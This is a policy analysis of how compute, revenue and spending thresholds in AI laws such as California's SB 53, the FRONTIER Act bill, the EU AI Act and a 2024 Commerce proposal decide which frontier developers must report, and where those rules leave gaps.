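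Halden's January model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. By the following January, a competitor could match it with about 3.3 × 10^25, and a year after that with about 5.6 × 10^24. The last model would fall below even a 10^25 threshold, although it would be just as capable as the one Halden had to report.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls tenfold in a little over 15 months. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. By about September 2027, the lower threshold would correspond to the same capability that 10^26 did at the time of the proposal.

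The delay in legislation is of a similar size. California enacted a threshold of 10^26 operations in September 2025, nearly two years after the Biden order introduced it. If efficiency had improved sixfold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations when the Biden order was issued would have needed about 3 × 10^24 by the time California acted. Even at threefold a year, it would have needed only 1.2 × 10^25, about an eighth of the threshold in the law.

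These calculations use one rate for everybody, which is too simple. Many improvements work only at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design such as mixture-of-experts might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A rate measured at the frontier may therefore exaggerate how quickly developers with ten chips can catch up, and the lower entries in the middle column are the least reliable. (Strictly, Davidson's small-scale figure is a factor of 1.1, so the saving is 9%.)

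Other evidence suggests the rate has gone up. Ho and colleagues published their estimate before most of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. The estimated growth rate for the largest runs could now be too high, because many of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26. A regulator would do better to re-estimate both rates every year from developers' filings than to write either into law.

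### Who can change the threshold

A number fixed in statute, as in SB 53, gives developers certainty, but only the legislature can change it. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology will recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, and lawmakers will decide whether to adopt them. The compute needed for a given capability halves in under five months, so an annual recommendation followed by a bill will always lag well behind.

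Regulators can usually move faster. The Biden order told the Commerce Department to define the reporting conditions and keep them up to date, with 10^26 as the default until it did. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold by a delegated act, secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block, normally within three months. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, so the threshold could move either way.

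The FRONTIER Act bill would let the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects companies against an agency that keeps expanding its authority, and it makes sense if the aim is to keep the number of regulated companies small. But the December disclosures show a need for reductions too. If developers could produce the capabilities that worried Congress in 2026 with 2.8 × 10^24 operations by 2028, the regulator could not lower the threshold to cover them. The bill's sponsors could keep most of the protection by allowing limited reductions, for example by no more than a factor of ten every two years and only for reporting duties.

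Another option is to set the threshold by formula. Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and expected it to capture only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Hooker also favours thresholds that move with the distribution of models. A formula would make the regulator's workload predictable without requiring a new rule each year.

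The drawback is that one developer's decision changes everyone else's duties. Suppose the largest run so far took 10^27 operations, which puts the threshold at 10^26. If a company then trains a model with 10^28, the threshold rises to 10^27, and a developer about to start a run of 5 × 10^26 no longer has to report it, even though its model will be just as capable. The formula also requires an accurate figure for the largest run, which is often secret. The formula suits a rule about the leading companies, but would be a poor way to track dangerous abilities.

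Designation lets a regulator cover a model regardless of its training compute, and the European Commission can already use it for models below its threshold. It works well for an exceptional model that someone has already noticed. It works less well as a substitute for updating the threshold, because the regulator has to build a case for each model, and there will be many cases if most frontier models are below the threshold.

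The best disclosure threshold is probably a number set by regulation, with a yearly review and the power to raise or lower it. Designation can then cover the exceptions, though companies would lose some certainty.

### Triggers based on capability

A law could also define covered models by what they can do instead of by training compute. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, does this in his incident-reporting bill, as does the June 2026 executive order for its voluntary framework, which gives the government access to leading models before release. A capability trigger does not go out of date when training becomes more efficient, and it can cover a distilled model as easily as the model it was distilled from.

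A capability threshold suits incident reporting better than advance notice. After an incident, a developer can hardly deny that its model was capable of what it did. Before release, somebody has to test the model and judge the result, and under a voluntary framework a developer that disagrees can decline to take part. The main practical advantage of counting operations is that a regulator can learn about a run before it starts, which neither incident reports nor pre-release tests allow.

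Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as models improve. Even a well-established index is imprecise near a cutoff. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% confidence interval from 140.9 to 143.7. If the law required a report at 142, nobody could say with confidence whether o1 had reached it. The best scores rise by 14 points a year, so that interval of almost three points represents about ten weeks of progress. This uncertainty is tolerable for a regulator following a trend, but a developer could easily use it to dispute whether a particular model had reached the threshold.

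However, a capability score would be harder for developers to manipulate than loss. Kaplan points out that to lower its score, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and auditors have a reasonable chance of catching a lie. He proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models.

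Access to unreleased models matters for any capability trigger. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3, almost seven points above Fable 5.2, its best released model. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, that gap is about six months of progress. A rule that relied on tests of public models would have missed the internal model, while a compute rule would have applied as soon as its training crossed the threshold, whether or not Anthropic released it.

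The two kinds of trigger can be combined. A developer might have to report any model that takes more than 10^25 operations, and any smaller one that scores above a set level on a common index. The compute threshold would give early notice of large runs, and the score would catch efficient models later. Halden's distilled model, at 10^24 operations, could be covered only by its score, and only if Halden had to test models that small.

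## Thresholds based on the size of the developer

A law can also cover Halden's distilled model by applying to Halden itself. If the company earns or spends enough, it must report on all its AI work, including training runs far too small to trigger a report on their own. The regulator uses company accounts rather than operation counts to decide who must report.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes a detailed case for this approach. It would keep some rules about models but have the developer's size determine who must follow them.

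### The argument for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan first argue that training compute is a weak guide to capability. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. That same month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. In their view, o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, although it beat many frontier models at coding and maths. A training threshold also doesn't count the time both models spend thinking, which improves their answers.

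Part of this criticism depends on the paper's narrow definition of "training compute", which a footnote limits to compute used before reinforcement learning. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill both count reinforcement learning as well. But Anthropic's December disclosures support the broader point, since the company's totals include post-training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that legislators can keep a definition of compute up to date. In one of their hard cases, a developer uses a covered model to find a more efficient design, then trains a powerful new model with too few operations to cross the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the duties that applied to the old model also apply to the new one. If states decided differently, the same model could count as a frontier model in one state but not in another.

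They are also wary of thresholds based on dangerous abilities. Researchers still disagree about how to measure those abilities, and the abilities may appear partway through training. A developer would have a reason not to look for them, because finding one would bring the developer under the law. This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on developers to report what they find, though less so for rules based on general capability scores, which companies like to advertise.

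Other risks do not come from any one model. A spy might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer might run hundreds of small models as a team, or pair a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons with a weaker model that knows about them. These examples are good reasons for duties that cover the whole company, but they don't show that the company's size should trigger those duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this, and discuss a compromise in which the rules cover a developer once it trains one model above 10^26 FLOP, and the duties then extend to everything it does.

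The best argument for using size is that companies change more slowly than models. The paper counts five to ten American firms at the frontier, and legislators can follow their budgets more easily than their training methods. US regulators similarly approve drugs one by one, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it is made, but they oversee the bank itself, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. AI models are more like bank products, because developers keep updating them and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

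The paper's sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Covered developers could report at fixed intervals on any major new abilities in their models, so nobody would have to decide where one model ends and another begins. Developers would still have to judge which decisions made between reports were important enough to disclose.

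Ball's own draft law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), requires a safety plan from developers that spent at least $1 billion over the preceding 36 months, an average of only about $333 million a year. The requirement has no compute threshold. The plan must state which models and training runs it covers and give reasons for any exclusions, so Halden could leave out its distilled model if it explained why.

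### Three tests that combine size with compute

Legislators have been more cautious. SB 53, whose definitions Counsel Stack reprints, adds a revenue test to its compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, adds both a revenue test and a spending test. The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June also adds both, but a developer needs to meet only one of them.

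| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act bill | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | A model above 10^26 | A model above 10^26 | Models above 10^25 |
| Financial test | Revenue over $500 million | Large: revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | AI revenue over $500 million, or over $1 billion on AI research and development |
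| Period | Previous calendar year | Previous 36 months, tested on the first of each month | One year |
| Affiliated companies | Included | Included | Not mentioned |
| If only the compute test is met | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | No duties |

The period over which a threshold is measured affects which developers it covers and when. A developer that spends $400 million on AI every year reaches a three-year total of $1.2 billion under the FRONTIER Act bill but stays well below Anthropic's annual figure. Under SB 53, a developer whose revenue for the year passes $500 million in February 2027 does not become a "large frontier developer" until January 2028.

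A California Assembly committee first added a revenue threshold of $100 million to the state's bill to avoid overburdening startups. According to a later Assembly analysis, by September 2025 legislators had raised it to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. Anthropic's proposals also moved toward a higher threshold. An earlier version, described in PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, suggested about $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

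Anthropic has since turned its framework into a draft federal bill, which Politico published in October. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft translates the framework into legislative language (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, also uses the framework to explain which developers Anthropic has in mind. Critics have mostly attacked other parts of the bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects to unlicensed evaluators, the difficulty of blocking a dangerous model and the limits on state law.

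All three tests apply only to developers whose models exceed a compute threshold, so a rich developer can avoid them if its models are small enough. A company could spend $5 billion a year on AI, train twenty models with 9 × 10^25 operations each, and have no duties under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act bill. Anthropic's lower threshold would cover that company, but not one that kept every model below 10^25 operations. Anthropic's December disclosures showed that a model below 10^26 can still be at the frontier.

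Small runs can also go uncovered after a developer qualifies. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, a large developer's safety framework has to cover each of its frontier models, defined as those above 10^26, so Halden's distilled model would still fall outside it. Anthropic's framework would require risk reports on every model a covered developer offers to customers, whatever its size, and on any substantially riskier model it uses internally. This is much closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal.

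### Two developers, three different answers

Two hypothetical developers have each trained one model above 10^26 operations. One is a new laboratory that earned $40 million in revenue over the past 36 months and spent $2 billion on AI research and development, including $1.2 billion in the last year. The other is a retailer with $600 million in revenue last year, nearly all from ordinary goods, and $300 million in AI spending over the past 36 months. At the rates used earlier for Halden's distilled model, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $210 million, so the retailer could have afforded one.

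| | New laboratory | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developer, but not large | Large frontier developer |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Frontier developer, but not large | Frontier developer, but not large |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Not covered |
| Ball's draft | Covered | Not covered |

SB 53 puts the heavier duties on the retailer because it counts revenue from groceries and shoes the same way as revenue from AI. The FRONTIER Act bill puts them on neither company. The retailer has spent too little on AI. The laboratory has spent twice the required amount, but its revenue is just over $10 million too low. Anthropic's framework covers the laboratory, because of its spending last year, but not the retailer, which has little revenue from AI.

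The laboratory's exemption is surprising because the bill's drafters apparently tried to prevent it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the finished bill, recounts its author's earlier criticism that a well-funded laboratory with no revenue owed nothing under a previous draft. The Future of Privacy Forum also noted that this draft, unlike the state laws, applied a revenue threshold even to "frontier developers". The post describes the problem as fixed, which is true of the basic duties, since they now apply to everyone who trains a model above 10^26. But the large tier now has a spending condition in addition to the revenue condition, so the laboratory still does not have to register or hire an auditor. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that both duties begin at the large tier.

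Removing the revenue condition from that tier would bring in the laboratory and leave out the retailer. That seems better for a regulator trying to follow AI development, since a laboratory can spend billions of dollars on research long before it earns much revenue.

### Gaps and workarounds

An efficient newcomer could fall below a threshold based only on spending. A laboratory could spend $210 million on a run of 10^26 operations and still be far below a $1 billion threshold. The price of such a run is also falling.

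Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread to developers well behind the frontier. They argue that the largest companies would still need their own rules because they would face distinctive risks, and that separate developer-based rules might work for smaller firms if there were few enough of them. They admit that they have no very good answer if there were too many, though they would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. This is a fair defence of regulating large companies, but it does not help a regulator find newcomers.

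A large developer might instead divide its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and they expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. Good drafting would still help. SB 53 includes companies that control one another "directly or indirectly", while the FRONTIER Act mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, the bill excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is presumably a mistake, and Congress could correct it in a few words.

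Joint ventures are harder to handle. Suppose two companies each own half of a venture that spends $600 million on AI over 36 months, and each spends another $500 million separately. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act bill defines "control", so each parent could argue that it does not control the venture. Ball's draft treats ownership of 25% of the voting interests as control, so each parent would have to add the venture's spending to its own, for a total of at least $1.1 billion. But an investor with a quarter of a laboratory's votes would also have to count all of the laboratory's spending, even if the investor had no say in what the laboratory trained.

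Foreign developers that publish their weights are hard to regulate under any national law, and a financial test makes this harder. The FRONTIER Act bill applies to entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a foreign company with American users, but a US regulator may have no practical way to make that company open its accounts. Outsiders can often estimate a published model's training compute, but not its developer's total spending. Ball's draft partly addresses this by treating a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the developer of the new version. A large American company that fine-tunes a foreign model would therefore be subject to the law because of its own spending, even if it had never pretrained a model.

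Companies can also reclassify their spending. For example, a developer that pays $3 billion for chips might spread the cost over five years in its accounts and show only $600 million a year. The FRONTIER Act bill prevents this by counting amounts paid or incurred, however the company books them. But it counts only costs "attributable to" AI development and related work, and the developer may also use the same chips to run models for customers. If the developer attributes 30% of the chips' cost to development, the total is $900 million, just below the threshold for the large tier. At 35%, it is $1.05 billion, which is above the threshold. Ball's draft counts only costs "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, so it might exclude the entire cost of the chips in both cases.

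Auditors can check what the developer paid, but the split between research and serving customers depends heavily on the developer's own records. The regulator could compare those records with logs of what the chips were doing. Total revenue is much harder to reclassify, which is the main advantage of SB 53's test, even though it misclassifies the retailer.

### Disclosure based on economic effects

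*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) describes technical thresholds as arbitrary and would instead base disclosure on how AI affects a company's business. It would use the "materiality" test that already governs public companies' reports to investors. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that might happen, US courts weigh both its probability and its size.

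Strauss and colleagues want a requirement for AI incidents similar to the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which gives public companies four business days to report a material incident. Examples of AI incidents include a model that misprices loans or the sudden loss of an outside model on which a product depends. Companies would not have to file when they updated a model unless the change significantly affected the business. They would also describe their AI risks and controls every year.

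To show that existing disclosures are inadequate, they collected 7,856 AI-related filings that US public companies made between November 2022 and September 2025 under the SEC's rules for reporting major events. A language model rated the tone of those with enough text, classifying 4,952 as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Most of the filings were about commercial news, and few were about safety. This suggests that companies use the filings partly to advertise, but it does not show how many material incidents companies left out.

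The proposal also has a gap, because the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when Strauss and colleagues wrote in October 2025 and so did not have to file these reports. A US company can have up to 2,000 shareholders of record before it has to register with the SEC, and an investment vehicle counts as one shareholder even if hundreds of people have invested through it. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind each vehicle. They would also require a company to start reporting once it reached a cap on private fundraising, such as $1 billion or 250 shareholders.

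Even with those changes, investors and AI regulators would often want different information. If the retailer were publicly traded and lost $50 million because of a small pricing model, it might have to tell investors within days, even though the model was far below any compute threshold. The new laboratory might have nothing material to disclose if it trained a model that was dangerously good at breaking into computer networks but kept it for internal use and lost no money.

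## What developers and computing providers must file regularly

The United States' most detailed rule for what, when and to whom AI developers must report never took effect. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed quarterly reports on large training runs and large computing clusters. The proposal combined a compute threshold with a schedule of questions, and any rule with the same design would have the same gaps.

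### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

The text in the Federal Register (2024) applied to American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. It did not mention American companies' subsidiaries formed under foreign law, so those subsidiaries' training runs might have gone unreported.

Either of two activities required a filing:

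- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The duty began when someone planned to do either within six months. BIS left models trained mainly on biological sequences for a separate survey.

The proposal counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, a question that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill leave open. It also defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But it applied the threshold to "any AI model training run" and included no instruction to add separate runs together, so a developer could reasonably have treated each episode of training as a separate run.

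Notices were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The April notice had to list everything planned up to 15 October, so BIS would normally have been notified twice of a run planned well in advance. But a developer could decide on a run just after one date and finish it before the next, because a cluster at the reporting threshold, working at 40% utilisation, needs only about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Few companies plan a large pretraining run at such short notice, but they might well plan reinforcement learning on an existing model that quickly.

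The first notice was just an email identifying the activity. The detail came afterwards, in answers to questions from BIS.

| What the developer does | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notifies BIS of a run or cluster | The next quarterly date |
| Answers BIS's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
| Completes an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days after BIS points out the gap |
| Answers questions that clarify earlier answers | 7 days, unless BIS grants an extension |
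| Confirms that it has no activity to report | Each of the next seven quarterly dates |

BIS had to ask about a developer's current and planned training, how the developer protected that training, who owned and held the model's weights, the results of red-teaming, and other matters of safety or national security, and it could add further topics. It expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, which is about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or two months of one person's time.

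### Whom BIS could question

BIS could send all of these follow-up questions only to anyone who had already notified it of a training run or cluster above a threshold. A company whose best model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, on a cluster below the cluster threshold, would never have received one, whatever the model could do.

Once a developer had filed, BIS could probably ask about its other models too. Its questions could cover any "dual-use foundation model", which the proposal defined as having dangerous abilities and at least tens of billions of parameters, with no minimum amount of compute. When Halden gave notice of its 2 × 10^26 run, BIS could therefore have asked about the older model. Halden might have objected, because the proposal's introduction says the reporting duties were meant for models that meet the technical thresholds.

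The design fails to catch the later training. If each of Halden's updates in April, July and October is a separate run, Halden does not have to report any of them in a notice. It would instead send BIS a statement each quarter that it had no applicable activities. Every statement would be true, even though the model's cumulative total passed 10^26 in July. The proposal tied new questions to a notice of activity, so these statements would not have triggered any.

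Without the statements, BIS could not have told a developer that had stopped large training runs from one that had stopped filing. They took little effort to write, and a developer could stop filing them after seven in a row. But a company that had never filed a notice did not have to file statements either.

BIS could also reach companies through compulsory surveys, and in January 2024 it sent one to developers it had identified itself. The proposal did not include such surveys in its regular reporting schedule.

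The public could comment until 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still described the rule as a proposal that November. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that had instructed Commerce to collect the information, and Commerce never issued a final rule.

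### Which regulators receive a compute figure

The EU AI Act is the clearest example among laws now in force of a rule that requires developers to report training compute without being asked. Under the Commission's guidelines, the notice that a developer must file at 10^25 operations has to include its compute estimate. The developer can argue in the same notice that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can still request the compute figure for a model below the threshold.

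California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Normally every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

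None of these filings has to include the model's training compute. At most, the state can infer from a report that the developer thinks its model exceeds 10^26 operations. Even that may be unclear, because the law lets a developer put the required information in a system card, a technical description that companies also publish for smaller models.

Outsiders therefore have to guess which models the law covers. Shortly after the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that analysts estimated only a few models were above the threshold, including models from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. Anthropic has since voluntarily disclosed that most of its 2026 models did not cross the threshold, but no filing under SB 53 would have included this information.

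This is awkward for SB 53, whose supporters describe its method as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report also treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the first decisions in carrying out the law, but California has no reported number to check when making that choice.

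The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the law's definitions are due by 1 January 2027, and the department has to consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers it. Companies will not be required to give it any compute figures to help with this. Adding a required compute figure to the confidential quarterly summaries would be an easy fix, because the reporting channel already exists and is exempt from the public records law.

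New York comes closer to being able to collect compute totals. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and the company renews it every two years or when the information materially changes. Compute is not listed, but the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", a new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad, so the department could probably require compute totals without a new law.

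A developer files the statement for the company as a whole rather than for each training run. A developer that filed in January 2027 could start three more large runs that year without filing again, unless the office treated each run as a material change.

Illinois followed California's approach in SB 315 and will also require yearly independent audits of developers' compliance with their safeguards, starting in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). An auditor might look at a compute total while deciding which models a safety plan covers, but the audit requirement alone would not give Illinois that figure.

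South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its safety duties apply to developers of systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, a threshold set by decree. These developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act itself does not require the submission to include the system's training compute, so the ministry may learn only that a developer considers itself covered.

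### The FRONTIER Act at the end of this Congress

The FRONTIER Act bill would create a federal register of large developers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, developers would file nearly the same information as in New York, including names, addresses, owners and contacts, and renew their registrations every year. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could prescribe the form of the statement, but the bill lacks New York's phrase about requiring further information. If the Under Secretary required a compute figure and a developer challenged it, the requirement would therefore be harder to defend than in New York.

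Large developers would also send risk summaries every three months, and every frontier developer would publish a report at release. A developer that released a model confidentially for security reasons could delay publication but would have to send the report to the Under Secretary. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to review the compute threshold at least every two years, taking better algorithms into account. That review would require data on training compute, which developers would not have to include in the summaries or reports.

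The penalty for operating without a registration would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is small compared with the $1 billion in AI spending that puts a developer in the large tier, but breaches of the bill's other reporting duties could carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The bill is unlikely to become law in this form. On 19 November its co-sponsor, Rep. Trahan, released a summary, but not the text, of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Since the sponsors are already rewriting the bill, they could add a line for training compute to the registration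 form.

| Rule | Main regular filing | Does it require a compute figure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks of reaching 10^25, or of knowing that a model will | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Report at release; three-monthly risk summaries | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Company statement, renewed every two years; the same reports and summaries | Not listed, but the regulator could add it |
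| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Results of risk management | Not in the Act |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Yearly company registration; report at release; three-monthly risk summaries | No |

### Before training, on crossing or at release

Halden's older model shows how much the date of a filing matters. It started the year at 5 × 10^25 operations and reached 8 × 10^25 in April. Suppose the next update ran from 1 to 30 July and took the total past 10^26 around 20 July. Suppose also that Halden released the model on 1 December, after the October update, and that each rule below has a threshold of 10^26 and counts all three updates.

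| When a filing is due | First filing about the older model |
|---|---|
| Before training that will cross the threshold | By 1 July |
| Within two weeks of crossing | By about 3 August |
| At release | 1 December |

A filing before training lets the regulator ask about security while there is still time to act on the answers. But this works only if the developer knows in advance how large the update will be. With reinforcement learning, a developer may keep training for as long as the scores keep rising. If Halden had planned to use 1.5 × 10^25 operations in July and then extended the run, it would have had nothing to file on 1 July.

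A rule that applies when a developer crosses the threshold does not depend on the developer's intentions, but it requires the company to track its total. The EU rule combines these two approaches. If Halden fixed the size of the July update on 15 June, an equivalent rule would make the notice due within two weeks, by 29 June, before the update began. If Halden extended the run unexpectedly, the two weeks would start when it realised that the total would cross the threshold.

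Release is the latest of the three dates and the easiest to observe, since outsiders can see the product and look for its report. Developers must also file a new report for each substantially modified version, whereas they give notice of crossing the threshold only once. But SB 53 leaves much of this to large developers, whose own safety frameworks describe how they decide whether a modification is big enough to need a new report. If Halden kept the model for its own researchers, it would never have to file a release report. That is a serious omission because companies' best internal models can be months ahead of their public ones.

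SB 53 covers a developer from the first day of a sufficiently large training run, but it does not require the developer to report the run to California that day. A new company with little revenue could start training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in January and release it in September without owing the state any regular filing in between.

For episodic training, reporting a running total each quarter would work better than reporting on any single date. Halden would report 8 × 10^25 for the older model after April, 1.1 × 10^26 after July and 1.4 × 10^26 after October. The regulator would see the model approaching the threshold, and Halden would not have to predict anything. The rule would need a lower threshold for reporting these totals, perhaps a tenth of the main one, and Halden's distilled model would still fall below it.

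### Registering clusters

The 2024 proposal required data centre owners to report large clusters even if they never trained a model. This was because an owner knows what it has built, even though a developer may not know how long it will train a model.

The Biden order's default definition had counted machines in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. BIS's proposal raised the speed to 300 and dropped the single-site condition, so two connected buildings could count as one cluster. The peak of 10^20 operations per second equals about 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at their 16-bit speed, or about half as many at their 8-bit speed. The proposal did not specify a number format, but it did exclude "sparsity", a technique that lets chips skip some zeros and that manufacturers use to advertise higher speeds.

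This threshold is too high to cover everyone who could train a large model. With 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a developer could perform 10^26 operations in about 146 days and each of Halden's updates in about 44 days. The owner would not have had to report these chips. A lower threshold would include them, but also many clusters that companies use for weather forecasting or serving customers.

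Registration also reveals little about who is using the chips. The Biden order had called for each cluster's location and total computing power, but BIS was only required to ask about topics concerning models, so it would have had to add a question to get even those two facts. A cloud company that owned a cluster did not have to name the tenants in its notice. A register is still useful because it shows a regulator where to ask, and it is one of the few regular filings that could lead the regulator to a developer it has never heard of.

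### What cloud firms can report

In January 2024 Commerce separately proposed requiring American cloud firms to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report within 15 days if one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was not in force when Trump revoked the Biden order. Its purpose was to stop foreign hackers and rivals from using US computers anonymously, so it would not have covered Halden, which is American. A Senate bill in the 118th U.S. Congress, which ended in January 2025, went further, covering oversight of frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing in a single section, but it did not pass.

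Cloud firms know who pays for an account, which chips the customer rents, how long the customer rents them and where the chips are. They can often see power use and the volume of network traffic. They usually cannot see the model, its training data or the purpose of the work, especially if the customer encrypts the work or rents whole machines and runs its own software on them.

Suppose Halden rented its chips for the April update. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips for 29 days. The cloud firm would see a large, steady job on closely connected chips, which looks like training. It would not know that the job was updating a model already trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of the time generating attempts,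 which from the outside resembles answering customers' questions.

A more realistic rule would ask cloud firms to report chip-hours, without asking them to decide what counts as training. It could require a report on any customer that used more than 10 million chip-hours in a quarter. Each of Halden's three updates would trigger a report, although none crossed 10^26. The distilled model would not, because it used only about 700,000 chip-hours. Many of the other reports would concern companies that run popular products and train very little, so the regulator would have to treat a report as a reason to ask a question, not as evidence of a large training run.

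Each cloud firm sees only its own accounts, as brokers do in the futures market. If Halden divided the April update equally among three firms, each would record about 7 million chip-hours and report nothing. A lower threshold would help, as would a common customer number that let the regulator add the accounts together. Neither would reveal work in Halden's own data centre, so the regulator needs cluster registration as well as cloud reports.

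### Privacy and competition

Cloud customers, including hospitals, banks and government departments, rent computers on the understanding that the provider will not inspect their work. A duty to identify dangerous training would push cloud firms toward doing so, which would give customers reason to move to a provider in another country. This is a strong objection to rules that depend on the purpose of a job, but a much weaker one to reporting chip-hours, which cloud firms already record for billing. Even from chip-hours, though, the government would learn when a company is making a major investment.

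The competition problem is more specific to AI, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent chips to AI developers while building their own models. If a law made them ask each large customer what it was training and how big the model would be, they would learn their rivals' plans. A regulator can avoid this by having the cloud firm report the customer's name and chip-hours, and having the developer explain directly to the regulator, in confidence, how it used those hours.

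## Powers to request information below the threshold

A cloud firm's report of chip-hours gives a regulator a reason to question Halden, but the regulator needs a separate legal power to make Halden answer. The European Union's AI Act includes such a power, while US officials mostly have to rely on older powers created for other purposes.

### The parts of a request

A targeted information request has six parts. Halden's older model had reached 8 × 10^25 operations by the end of April, and a request about it might look like this:

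| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Halden, which developed the model |
| Ground | A credible report that the model has become better at breaking into networks |
| Subject | Every run that changed the model's weights since January, with its dates and operations |
| Deadline | 14 days |
| Penalty | A fine for silence or a false answer |
| Secrecy | Officials may not publish the answer or show it to competitors |

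The grounds for a request are the hardest part of the power to draft. Above a disclosure threshold, crossing it is itself the ground. Below the threshold, the law has to supply another, such as a complaint, an incident or a suspected breach. If only incidents qualify, the regulator has to wait until something has gone wrong, but if any reason qualifies, officials could harass a company that had merely criticised them.

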